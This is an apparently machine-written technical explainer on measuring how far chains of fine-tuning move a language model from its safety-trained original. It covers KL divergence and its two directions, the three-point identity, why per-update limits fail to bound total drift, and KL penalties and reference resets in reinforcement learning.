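# Measuring how far repeated fine-tuning moves a model from its original

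## Repeated fine-tuning and the measurement of change

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its main training. Developers use it to teach a model a subject, a format or a set of rules, and they often do it more than once. For example, a company may fine-tune a released model on its own data, then fine-tune the result again months later when the task has changed. Each round may change the model only a little, but the total change over many rounds can be large, and it can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change, such as the refusal of dangerous requests. Anyone who wants to limit the total change must first decide how to measure it.

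### Models, updates and chains

For measurement, a language model is treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and these probabilities add up to one. The model works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Under this definition, two models with different weights count as the same model if they give every response the same probability for every prompt.

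Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its probability distribution over responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example responses and training raises their probability. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In both cases, some other responses must become less likely because the probabilities sum to one. An update is one round of fine-tuning, possibly thousands of gradient steps, that turns model πₖ into model πₖ₊₁. A series of updates produces a chain π₀, π₁, …, πₙ, where π₀ is the original model.

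In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a realistic chain of fine-tuning. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples for each subject. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from bias. With ordinary training, it fell from 91.4 to 43.6 over the chain. The score on the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and a test of general knowledge hardly changed (46.1 to 44.8). A developer who checked only the subjects and general knowledge would have missed the loss of safety.

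Public chains can run much longer than three updates. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found chains nearly 40 generations long. Some of those generations are merges of several models or compressed copies, so there are fewer rounds of training than generations.

### Which model is the "base"?

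Much of the literature measures change from "the base model", a phrase with at least three meanings. It often means the pretrained model, which has learned to predict text and has had no safety training. Guo and colleagues use it to mean the safety-trained chat model before any adaptation. On Hugging Face, the "base_model" tag identifies a model's immediate parent, which may itself have been fine-tuned several times.

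The choice matters for safety because a pretrained model is a poor standard of good behaviour. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.7% on the benchmark's URR measure, where higher is worse. A medical model built on it, whose training data included safety-focused medical instructions, scored 23.9%. A strict limit on how far the model could move from that base would have hindered this improvement.

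The opposite case is probably more common. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that safety-trained models tend to slide back towards their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further. Such a model gets closer to the pretrained "base" as it gets further from the safety-trained one.

Here, "original model" means the model at the start of the fine-tuning chain. In the Llama-2 example, this is the safety-trained release. Studies that start from a pretrained model instead are identified as such.

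### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of the gap between two models is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single prompt x and two models P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y|x) · log [ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ], summed over all responses y.

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under P to its probability under Q, with each response weighted by how often P gives it. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. Under the conventions in TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)*, a response that P never gives adds nothing, while a response that P sometimes gives and Q never gives makes the divergence infinite.

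That is the figure for one prompt. To compare two models in general, one averages it over a set of prompts D:

KL over D = the average, for x drawn from D, of KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)).

No one can sum over every possible response, so in practice researchers estimate the divergence from samples.

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Some sources use base 2 and report bits, each equal to 0.693 nats. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a page of the dit software documentation, a coin that lands heads three times in four diverges from a fair coin by 0.1887 bits, or 0.131 nats. The fair coin diverges from the biased coin by 0.144 nats.

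For the coins the order makes little difference. For safety it can make a large one. Suppose the original model, on some dangerous prompt, refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and that after fine-tuning the odds are even. With the newer model first, the divergence is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) = 1.956 − 0.342 = 1.61 nats.

With the older model first, it is

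0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.64 nats.

The first figure is two and a half times the second, although both compare the same two models. Compliance has become fifty times more likely. The first calculation gives this change a weight of one half, because the newer model complies half the time, while the second gives it a weight of one hundredth. If the original model had never complied, the first figure would be infinite and the second would be 0.69.

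From here on, KL divergences are written with the newer model first, as KL(newer ‖ older), unless noted otherwise. This is the usual order in reinforcement learning, where the samples come from the model being trained. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls this the reverse KL and the other order the forward KL.

Some relevant work uses the other order. Guo and colleagues add a training term that puts the older model first. They argue that this order penalises the new model for giving low probability to responses the safe model favoured, and they report that safety was 1.8 points lower with the reverse order. Their "older" model is the one just before the current update, not the original. *RL's Razor*, a paper on forgetting that Lambert discusses, measures change with the original model first. Figures measured in one order cannot simply be converted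 to the other. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes reward training with a penalty in each order and derives a separate optimal model for each.

The ambiguity about the "base" also affects KL figures. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on different selections of harmless examples. One selection contained the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, and another contained examples with gradients near the median size. They measured the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and both the pretrained and safety-trained models, but do not state the order of the models in the KL.

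| Starting model | Examples | Attack success | KL, pretrained | KL, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | near the median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. In both families, the less safe fine-tune is closer to the pretrained model than the safer one is, and further from the safety-trained model. A developer who measured divergence from the pretrained model and chose the fine-tune with the smaller value would have chosen the less safe model in both families.

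### Penalties, hard limits and the tilted optimum

KL divergence is also a tool for controlling training. The standard method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind most chat assistants, is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the model diverges from the reference model, π_ref, and the coefficient β sets its strength. The reference need not be the original model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes it as often, but not necessarily, the model before fine-tuning. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, note that human-feedback training almost always keeps the initial fine-tuned model as the reference, whereas PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm it borrows from, typically used the previous iterate. When developers align a model in several stages, they may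 also use the model from one stage as the reference for the next.

A hard limit instead sets a budget B and allows only models with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ B. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states the constraint in this form. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) seeks the small update that gains most on the target task while keeping drift elsewhere within a fixed budget. It measures this drift from the base model on a separate reference set and applies the budget to a quadratic approximation of the divergence, which suits small updates.

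With a penalty, the model can move almost any distance from the reference if the reward is high enough, whereas a hard limit fixes the maximum divergence in advance, whatever the reward. For a given reward, a suitable penalty coefficient β will usually bring the model to a chosen divergence, but that β is hard to find. Lambert recounts that the first paper to apply human-feedback training to language models used a controller to adjust β. The controller raised β when the measured divergence was above a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time. Later practice returned to a small fixed β, and several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, so nothing in their objective ties the model to a reference.

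With the penalty in place, the best possible model has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or in short π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

Here r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls this an exponential tilt of the reference, and gives an identity that amounts to a short proof. For a single prompt, and for any model π,

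average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is optimal at zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*.

The strength of the tilt depends on β. The model in the earlier example complies 1% of the time. Suppose a faulty reward function gives it 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With β = 1, the probability of compliance is multiplied by about 2.7 before rescaling, and the optimum complies 2.7% of the time, at a divergence of 0.01 nats. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the optimum complies 99.6% of the time, at 4.56 nats. Both runs have a KL penalty to the same safe reference, so the presence of a penalty is little indication of how far a model has moved.

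The reference matters as much as β. If the reference already complies half the time, the gentle setting of β = 1 leads to 73% compliance, compared with 2.7% for the safe reference. If the reference gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that real language models rarely assign an exact zero, though the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. Cha and Cho argue that the penalty also makes it very hard to train a desirable behaviour back in once the reference has lost it.

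### Three ways to count

All of this concerns one pair of models at a time. A chain of fine-tuned models has many pairs, and there are three natural ways to base a constraint on them.

A per-update limit caps the divergence between each model and the one just before it:

KL(πₖ ‖ πₖ₋₁) ≤ ε for every k from 1 to n.

*MMLA* (2026), a proposal for systems that go on learning, uses a version in which each update has its own allowance.

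The path sum adds up the divergences along the way:

KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + … + KL(πₙ ‖ πₙ₋₁).

The direct divergence ignores the route and compares the current model with the original:

KL(πₙ ‖ π₀).

*TMS* (2026) works with this last quantity, prompt by prompt, to bound how much a fine-tuned model's scores on other tasks can change.

For the chain from chat model to medicine to law to code, the first method checks the KL divergence of each of the three updates separately, the second adds the three figures together, and the third compares the coding model directly with the chat model. KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The direct figure can therefore exceed the sum, and a developer cannot rely on capping the steps to limit the total change. A developer who can enforce only one of the three limits has to decide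 which one keeps a much-updated model close to the one originally checked for safety.

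## Why divergences along a path do not add up

KL divergence breaks the triangle inequality even in the simple case of the model that learns to comply with a dangerous request. The direct divergence from 1% compliance to 50% was 1.61 nats. Suppose the developer got there in two updates, by way of a model that complies 10% of the time. Then

KL(10% ‖ 1%) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) = 0.144 nats

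KL(50% ‖ 10%) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats.

The path sum is 0.655 nats, well under half the direct divergence. If the budget were one nat, the final model would pass when measured by the path sum but fail when measured by the direct divergence.

### The three-point identity

The size of the gap has an exact formula. Let R be the original model, Q the model after one update and P the model after another. For any output, log(P/R) = log(P/Q) + log(Q/R). Averaging both sides over P's outputs gives

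KL(P ‖ R) = KL(P ‖ Q) + Σ P · log(Q/R).

The last sum is nearly KL(Q ‖ R), except that it weights the outputs by P's probabilities instead of Q's. Correcting for that gives the three-point identity:

KL(P ‖ R) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ R) + Σ (P − Q) · log(Q/R).

The equation holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the average over a set of prompts. Whether the divergences add up depends only on the final sum, the cross term. In this term, log(Q/R) is positive for outputs that the earlier update made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The sign of P − Q shows the same for the later update.

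The cross term is positive when the later update moves probability towards outputs that the earlier one had already favoured. In the example, the later update moves 0.4 of the probability from refusing to complying, and the cross term is

0.4 · log(0.1/0.01) − 0.4 · log(0.9/0.99) = 0.959 nats,

which is the difference between 1.614 and 0.655.

The cross term is negative when the later update undoes some of the earlier one. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's compliance from 1% to 50%, and safety training then lowers it to 10%. The path sum is 1.98 nats and the cross term is −1.84 nats, so the direct divergence is 0.14 nats.

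The divergences add exactly when log(Q/R) has the same average under P as under Q. This happens if the two updates change unrelated behaviors. Suppose the earlier update changes only how often the model complies, and the later one changes only how often it uses bullet points, equally for refusals and compliant answers. Then log(Q/R) depends only on whether the model complies, and the later update doesn't change how often it does, so the average stays the same. The divergences also add exactly if the two updates affect separate sets of prompts.

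The finance paper *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) calls the identity an exact law of cosines. The ordinary law of cosines relates the *squares* of a triangle's sides, and KL divergence behaves more like a squared distance than a distance. Squared distances violate the triangle inequality along any straight line. If you travel from milepost 0 to milepost 2 through milepost 1, the squared distances of the two legs add up to 2, but the squared distance of the whole trip is 4.

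In this picture, the angle at Q determines how the direct divergence compares with the path sum. If the angle is obtuse, the path carries on in roughly the same direction and the direct divergence exceeds the sum. If it is a right angle, the divergences add exactly, as in Pythagoras' theorem. If it is acute, the path turns back and the direct divergence is less than the sum. The triangle is not quite an ordinary flat one, because the line from Q towards P is formed by averaging probabilities, while the line towards R is formed by averaging log probabilities and rescaling. *On geodesic triangles with right angles in a dually flat space* (2019) treats this more general geometry and recovers the ordinary law of cosines as a special case.

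The cross term has a more practical reading when the earlier update was reward training with a KL penalty. If that training reached its optimum, Q is proportional to R · exp(r/β), so log(Q/R) equals r/β minus a constant. The constant cancels, since the probabilities in P and Q both sum to one, and the cross term becomes

(average reward of P − average reward of Q) / β.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the three-point identity and the formula for the optimum from one short equation. P can be any distribution, so the later update can have any purpose. The direct divergence exceeds the path sum if the later update further raises the earlier update's average reward, and equals it if that average stays the same. For the same change in reward, a smaller β makes the cross term larger.

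For a longer chain, one applies the identity at each update:

The divergence of the final model from the original, KL(πₙ ‖ π₀), equals the path sum, which is the total of the divergences KL(πₖ₊₁ ‖ πₖ) between successive models, plus the sum, over updates k = 1 to n − 1, of Σ (πₖ₊₁ − πₖ) · log(πₖ/π₀), where Σ runs over the model's possible outputs. The path sum therefore equals KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) only when these additional terms sum to zero.

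Each cross term depends on how a new update relates to all the change accumulated before it, so it cannot be calculated from the divergences between neighbouring models alone. Measuring the total divergence therefore requires keeping the original model, or at least its probabilities, for comparison.

### Ten updates of 0.01 nats

Gaussian distributions illustrate how much the sum of divergences along a path can differ from the divergence between its endpoints. If two Gaussians in a space of many dimensions have variance one in every direction and differ only in their means, the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between those means. An update of 0.01 nats therefore moves the mean by √0.02, or about 0.141. Ten such updates have a path sum of 0.1 nats, whatever their directions.

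| Path of the mean | Distance from start | Path sum | Direct divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten moves in the same direction | 1.414 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ten moves at right angles to one another | 0.447 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five moves out and five back | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

On the straight path, the distances add, so the final distance is ten times that of a single update and the divergence is a hundred times as large. When the updates are at right angles, the squared distances add, and so do the divergences. On the path that returns, the direct divergence peaks at 0.25 nats after five moves and then falls to zero, so a single check at the end would miss the movement.

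Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, give the general rule that, for Gaussians with the same variances, the direct divergence equals the path sum multiplied by an alignment factor. For n updates, this factor lies between 0 and n. It is n if all the updates are identical, 1 if they are at right angles to one another, and below 1 only if they cancel on balance. If each update is limited to ε, the direct divergence can reach n²ε, while the path sum can reach only nε. After 100 updates of 0.01 nats, the path sum is 1 nat, but the direct divergence can be as high as 100 nats.

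### Small updates to a language model

Language models are not Gaussians, but for small changes in the weights their KL divergence has almost the same form. Suppose an update changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ. The divergence is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so Δ = 0 is the bottom of a valley, where the slope is flat. The first term that matters is then the quadratic one:

KL(π_θ+Δ ‖ π_θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

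F is the Fisher information matrix. To calculate it, one takes the gradient of an output's log probability with respect to the weights, multiplies every pair of the gradient's entries to form a matrix, and averages that matrix over prompts and the model's own outputs. The approximation error shrinks with the cube of the size of Δ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, note that the two orders of KL have the same second derivatives where the distributions coincide. The order of the models therefore makes no difference to this accuracy.

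The expression ΔᵀFΔ is a squared length in which some directions count more than others. A change in the weights that does not alter any output probability has a squared length of zero, however large the change is.

A comparison of two training methods shows how much the weighting by F can matter. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in succession. They used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for one run and evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well, for the other. After the arithmetic task, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO, but the KL divergence on that task's prompts was 0.21 nats for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO. Per unit of squared distance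 in the weights, GRPO's update had about 14,000 times the effect on the output distribution.

For two successive small updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, expanding the square gives

½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)ᵀF(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = ½Δ₁ᵀFΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀFΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀFΔ₂.

The last term is the cross term, now written as an inner product between the two updates. It is positive if the updates point the same way in the directions that affect the outputs.

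The quadratic approximation is accurate only if F stays roughly constant between the models. For a single compliance probability p that changes by d, the approximation is d²/(2p(1 − p)). A change from 10% to 11% compliance gives 0.00056 nats, close to the exact 0.00054, but a change from 10% to 50% gives 0.89 nats against an exact 0.51. A budget that relies on the quadratic form is therefore sound for one modest update but increasingly unreliable as the chain of updates grows.

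### Cutting one change into many updates

Because the divergence is approximately quadratic in the parameter change, dividing the same change into more updates makes the path sum smaller. If a fixed straight change Δ is divided into n equal updates of Δ/n, each update has a divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ/n². The path sum is therefore about ½ΔᵀFΔ/n, whereas the direct divergence does not depend on n.

The table below gives exact figures for two paths. In the first, the Gaussian mean moves far enough for a direct divergence of 1 nat. In the second, the model goes from 1% to 50% compliance in equal steps of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

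| Number of updates | Path sum, Gaussian | Path sum, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0113 |
| *Direct divergence, in every row* | *1.00* | *1.61* |

The path sum can therefore be arbitrarily small for the same final model, and it also depends on how often the developer measures the change. Suppose a training run of 10,000 gradient steps follows a straight path. For the same run, a developer who compares saved copies of the model every 1,000 steps will report about ten times the path sum of one who compares them every 100 steps. This would be a strange property for a safety limit. The problem is specific to adding KL divergences along a path that keeps its direction. Some other measures of change add up properly, and if every small step is at right angles to the others, the sum of KL divergences is the same however finely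 one divides the path.

### Which way real updates point

Some evidence suggests that real updates align with each other, some that they are orthogonal, and some that they oppose each other. None of it directly measures the KL cross term between rounds of language-model fine-tuning.

When Rostami and colleagues fine-tuned image models, the mean cosine between consecutive updates was 0.87 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These updates were steps within a single run, however, and common optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, carrying over about nine tenths of it at each step. That alone would give neighbouring steps a cosine near 0.9 even if the gradients were random noise. The high cosine is a good reason to expect a path sum over individual gradient steps to understate the total change, but it is little evidence of whether a medical fine-tune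 and a later legal one move the model in the same direction.

Under evolution strategies, successive tasks move the weights at nearly right angles to each other. Hoy and colleagues measured the distance from the original weights after each of the four tasks as 87.3, 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0. If every task moved the weights the same distance at right angles to the others, the last figure would be 87.3 · √4, or 174.6, compared with 349 if all the moves pointed the same way. The moves are nearly perpendicular because most of the movement is random drift, and random directions in a space of four billion weights are almost always close to perpendicular. But these are plain distances, calculated without F. Most of the drift is in directions that hardly affect the task, so the moves could be aligned in the few directions that do matter without visibly changing these totals.

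Changes from successive rounds can also partly cancel. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a model in seven rounds and tracked its internal representations of generic text. It divided the squared change from start to finish by the sum of the squared changes in each round. This ratio, the equivalent of the alignment factor, could be as high as 7, but it was below 1 in every arm of the experiment, ranging from 0.145 to 0.559. The lowest value came from an arm that stored new knowledge in a lookup table. Each round in that arm largely reversed the previous round's effect on the representations, though the individual changes were not especially small.

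The alignment probably depends on what the rounds have in common. Different subjects may move a model in different directions, while every round may also reward some shared habit, such as answering the question instead of refusing. In that case, most of the change would accumulate like perpendicular steps, whose squared lengths add, while the change in refusals would accumulate like steps in a straight line, whose lengths add. An alignment factor averaged over the whole model could easily hide this difference.

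### A bound for Gaussians

A developer who does not know the cross term might still hope for a worst case: if one update costs ε₁ and the next costs ε₂, how large can the direct divergence be? For Gaussians there is an answer. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that for small updates it is below roughly 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), whatever the number of dimensions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact maximum:

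ε₁ + ε₂ + ½ [w(2ε₁) − 1] · [w(2ε₂) − 1],

where w(t) is the larger of the two solutions of x − log x = 1 + t. For small updates this is close to

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

When two small updates each have a divergence of ε, the older bound gives 8ε and the exact one gives 4ε, so the worst case is half what the older bound allowed. The tighter bound is useful in safe reinforcement learning, where researchers use the inequality to extend a guarantee for one update to several.

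| Divergences of the two updates | Path sum | Largest possible direct divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0428 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4982 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 8.1434 |
| 0.001 and 1 | 1.001 | 1.1142 |

In the last row, an update of 0.001 nats can add 0.114 nats, over a hundred times as much, to the direct divergence when it is combined with an update of 1 nat.

For small updates, the largest possible total divergence is close to that of the straight-line case, in which the square roots of the divergences add. For larger updates, it is well above that. Two shifts of the mean by 1 nat each produce a total of at most 4 nats, while the maximum for any two updates of 1 nat each is 8.14 nats. Xiao and colleagues show that the maximum occurs when the mean stays fixed and the distribution keeps widening along one direction. In this example, the variance goes from 0.22 to 1 to 4.5.

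The direct divergence grows much faster than n² when each of n updates multiplies the variance by the same factor. An update of 0.01 nats can multiply the variance by 1.21. Ten such updates in a row produce a direct divergence of 2.0 nats, twice what ten aligned moves of the mean produce. Fifty produce about 8,000 nats, while the divergences along the path sum to 0.5 nats. So even where a relaxed triangle inequality exists, it is of little use for a long chain.

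### No bound for language models

For distributions in general there is no such maximum, even for two updates. Suppose the original model gives a particular output the probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This sounds absurdly small, but a response of 500 tokens has that probability if each token has a probability of about 0.135. One update raises the output to 0.0001 and the next raises it to 0.01, while all other outputs shrink in proportion. The divergences are

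original to middle: 0.0001 · log(0.0001/e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) + 0.9999 · log(0.9999) ≈ 0.099 nats

middle to newest: 0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats

original to newest: 0.01 · log(0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 9.9 nats.

The divergences along the path sum to 0.135 nats, but the direct divergence is over 70 times as large. For two Gaussian updates of these sizes, the direct divergence could be at most about 0.30 nats.

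The divergences do not add up because each one weights log ratios by the newer model's probabilities. The first update multiplies the output's probability by an astronomical factor, but the output then appears only once in 10,000 samples, so the average log ratio is small. The second update multiplies the probability by only 100, but the direct comparison then gives the log of the astronomical factor a weight of one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. As a rule of thumb for this kind of chain, the direct divergence is about the first update's divergence times the factor by which the second update multiplies the output's probability. Here that is 0.099 × 100.

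That factor has no upper limit. If the probability instead starts at e⁻¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, rises to one in a million, and then rises to 0.01, each update has a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, but the direct divergence is about 1,000 nats. Tightening the cap on each update does not limit the factor. For any cap, one can choose a middle probability q and a final probability p so that p/q is enormous while p · log(p/q), roughly the divergence of the second update, stays under the cap. The original probability can then be low enough for the divergence of the first update to reach the cap.

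This does not happen with Gaussians because a few numbers, the means and variances, determine all their probabilities. To raise the probability of a far-off region to 1%, the whole Gaussian has to shift or widen, so the divergence of that update will be large. A language model can learn to give one particular response to one prompt with hardly any change to its other responses, and fine-tuning often aims to do this. The Gaussian result does apply to policies with Gaussian outputs, such as a controller that chooses a robot's continuous movements. Rostami and colleagues also use Gaussians for neural networks, but these describe uncertainty about the weights, so the divergence between them is not the divergence between two models' responses.

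One can recover a bound by restricting the ratios themselves. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) shows that the size of the cross term is at most

2 · TV(P, Q) · α,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any one event, and α is the largest absolute value of log(Q/R) for any output. In the example with e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, TV is 0.0099 and α is 991, so the bound is 19.6 nats, twice the true value of 9.8. The trouble is the size of α for whole responses, because the log ratios of the tokens add up. If an update makes each token of a 500-token response just 10% more likely, the log ratio for the response is already 48.

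## The case for limiting each update

Caps on the size of each update are standard in reinforcement learning. They are meant to keep training reliable, and they do not limit the total change over many updates. The gradients and rewards used in training come from responses that the current model has just generated, and these are a poor guide to models that behave very differently. On this view, the next update should be measured from the current model, however far that model has already moved from the original.

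### Estimates that hold only nearby

In REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method for language models, the model generates a batch of responses. The weights then move in the direction of the average, over the batch, of

reward × gradient of the response's log probability.

This average is only correct for the current model. After a large update, the model gives different responses, and the average over the old batch may give the wrong direction for the next update. But generating responses is slow, so developers prefer to take several gradient steps per batch. To correct for the change in the model, they multiply each response's contribution by an importance weight, π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x). If the model has barely moved, the weights are all close to one. If some response has become 50 times as likely, each sample of it gets a weight of 50, and the estimate depends mostly on whether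 that response happened to be sampled.

The argument also has a formal version for safety. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound from earlier work on agents that act step by step and incur a cost for each unsafe action. When such an agent moves from policy π to policy π′ ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions), its expected total cost rises by at most

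(rise estimated on the states that π visits) + 2γδ/(1 − γ)² · √(½ KL(π′ ‖ π)).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later costs count, and δ is the largest average change in cost, in any state, from letting π′ choose one action before π takes over again. The second term allows for the error in the estimate. It shrinks as the two policies get closer and does not depend on the original policy. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the second term is 1,400 times δ.

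The argument is less clear for rewards. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, which usually come from the model at the start of the run. Its scores should therefore be most reliable near that model, which is a reason to keep it as the fixed reference. The current model is the better reference if the developer keeps collecting comparisons on new responses, or if the reward works equally well for any model's responses, as a check of the final answer to a maths problem does.

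### From trust regions to reference resets

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to hold. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward within a cap on the KL divergence from the current policy. In 2017, PPO replaced the cap with clipping, which is simpler. Once a response's importance weight has left a narrow band around one, pushing it further out no longer improves the training objective. Both methods drew on theoretical work from the early 2000s that guaranteed improvement from small updates (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*).

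Training from human feedback added a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, usually the model at the start of the run. In ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, this penalty could come to dominate the loss and slow learning as the model moved away from the reference. ProRL therefore replaced the reference with the latest model whenever the reward stagnated, which brought the penalty back to zero. DeepSeek's training procedures also reset the reference periodically. The recipes for Kimi K1.5 and K2 do so implicitly, since their loss compares each new model with the most recent one.

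### How a fixed reference can stall training

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why resets work. They start from a measure called response coverage:

C = the average, over prompts, of 1 / (the model's probability of giving a best response),

where a best response is one with the highest possible reward. For a single prompt, C is the number of samples one expects to need before seeing a best response, so it is really a cost, and lower is better.

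The paper's main negative result concerns REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty towards the original model. For any ε up to 1/64, the paper constructs a problem with one prompt and an original model whose coverage cost is at most 6. To get within ε of the highest possible reward and stay there, training must first pass through a model whose coverage cost is about exp(c/√ε). The number of steps grows at least in proportion to that coverage cost. The paper does not specify the constant c, but if it were 1, the coverage cost would reach 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and 485 million for ε = 0.0025.

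The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong until it stopped improving. The result holds for exact gradients, so noisy sampling does not explain it. The problem is also easy, since 25 samples from the original model would include a best response 99% of the time.

It may seem strange that the best response can become rarer while the average reward goes up. Suppose there are three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The average reward is 0.767. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each response, REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to

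probability × (reward − average reward).

For the best response this is 1/6 × 0.233, or 0.039. For the second-best it is 2/3 × 0.133, or 0.089. The second-best response gains more than twice as fast because it is more common, and since the probabilities have to sum to one, the best response's probability falls. In this example the drop is slight and soon reverses. In the construction by Huang and colleagues, it continues until the best response is so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and training plateaus for an enormous number of steps.

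A KL penalty towards the original acts too late to prevent this collapse in coverage if β is small enough for the model to end up within ε of the highest reward, which requires β to be at most of the order of ε. The penalty does discourage the model from dropping a response that the original gave one time in six, because it effectively adds β · log(π_ref/π) to the response's reward. But with β = 0.01, the best response has to become 22,000 times rarer before the penalty adds even 0.1, and by then the coverage has already collapsed. A larger β would act sooner, but it would also keep the model well short of the highest reward.

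Resets remove this dilemma because each round only has to improve a little on the last, so β can stay around 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. If every round reaches its optimum, the best responses never become rarer, and the gap after t rounds is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the original's coverage cost. With C = 6 and β = 1, the gap is below 0.01 after 180 rounds.

Real training rounds stop short of the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the shortfall is small enough, but their condition is strict. In the same example, meeting it would take 249 rounds, each ending within about six billionths of a nat of its optimum. On at least 80% of prompts, every model along the way would then give a best response at least half as often as the original did. A much looser condition might also be enough.

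How much of this carries over to practice is uncertain. The collapse theorem shows that a bad case exists, but nobody has established how often such cases arise with real language models. The full guarantees for resets cover models in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of frozen features, and they treat each response as a single unit. Common recipes take one to four gradient steps on each batch, whereas the theory suggests solving each round's optimization problem much more thoroughly.

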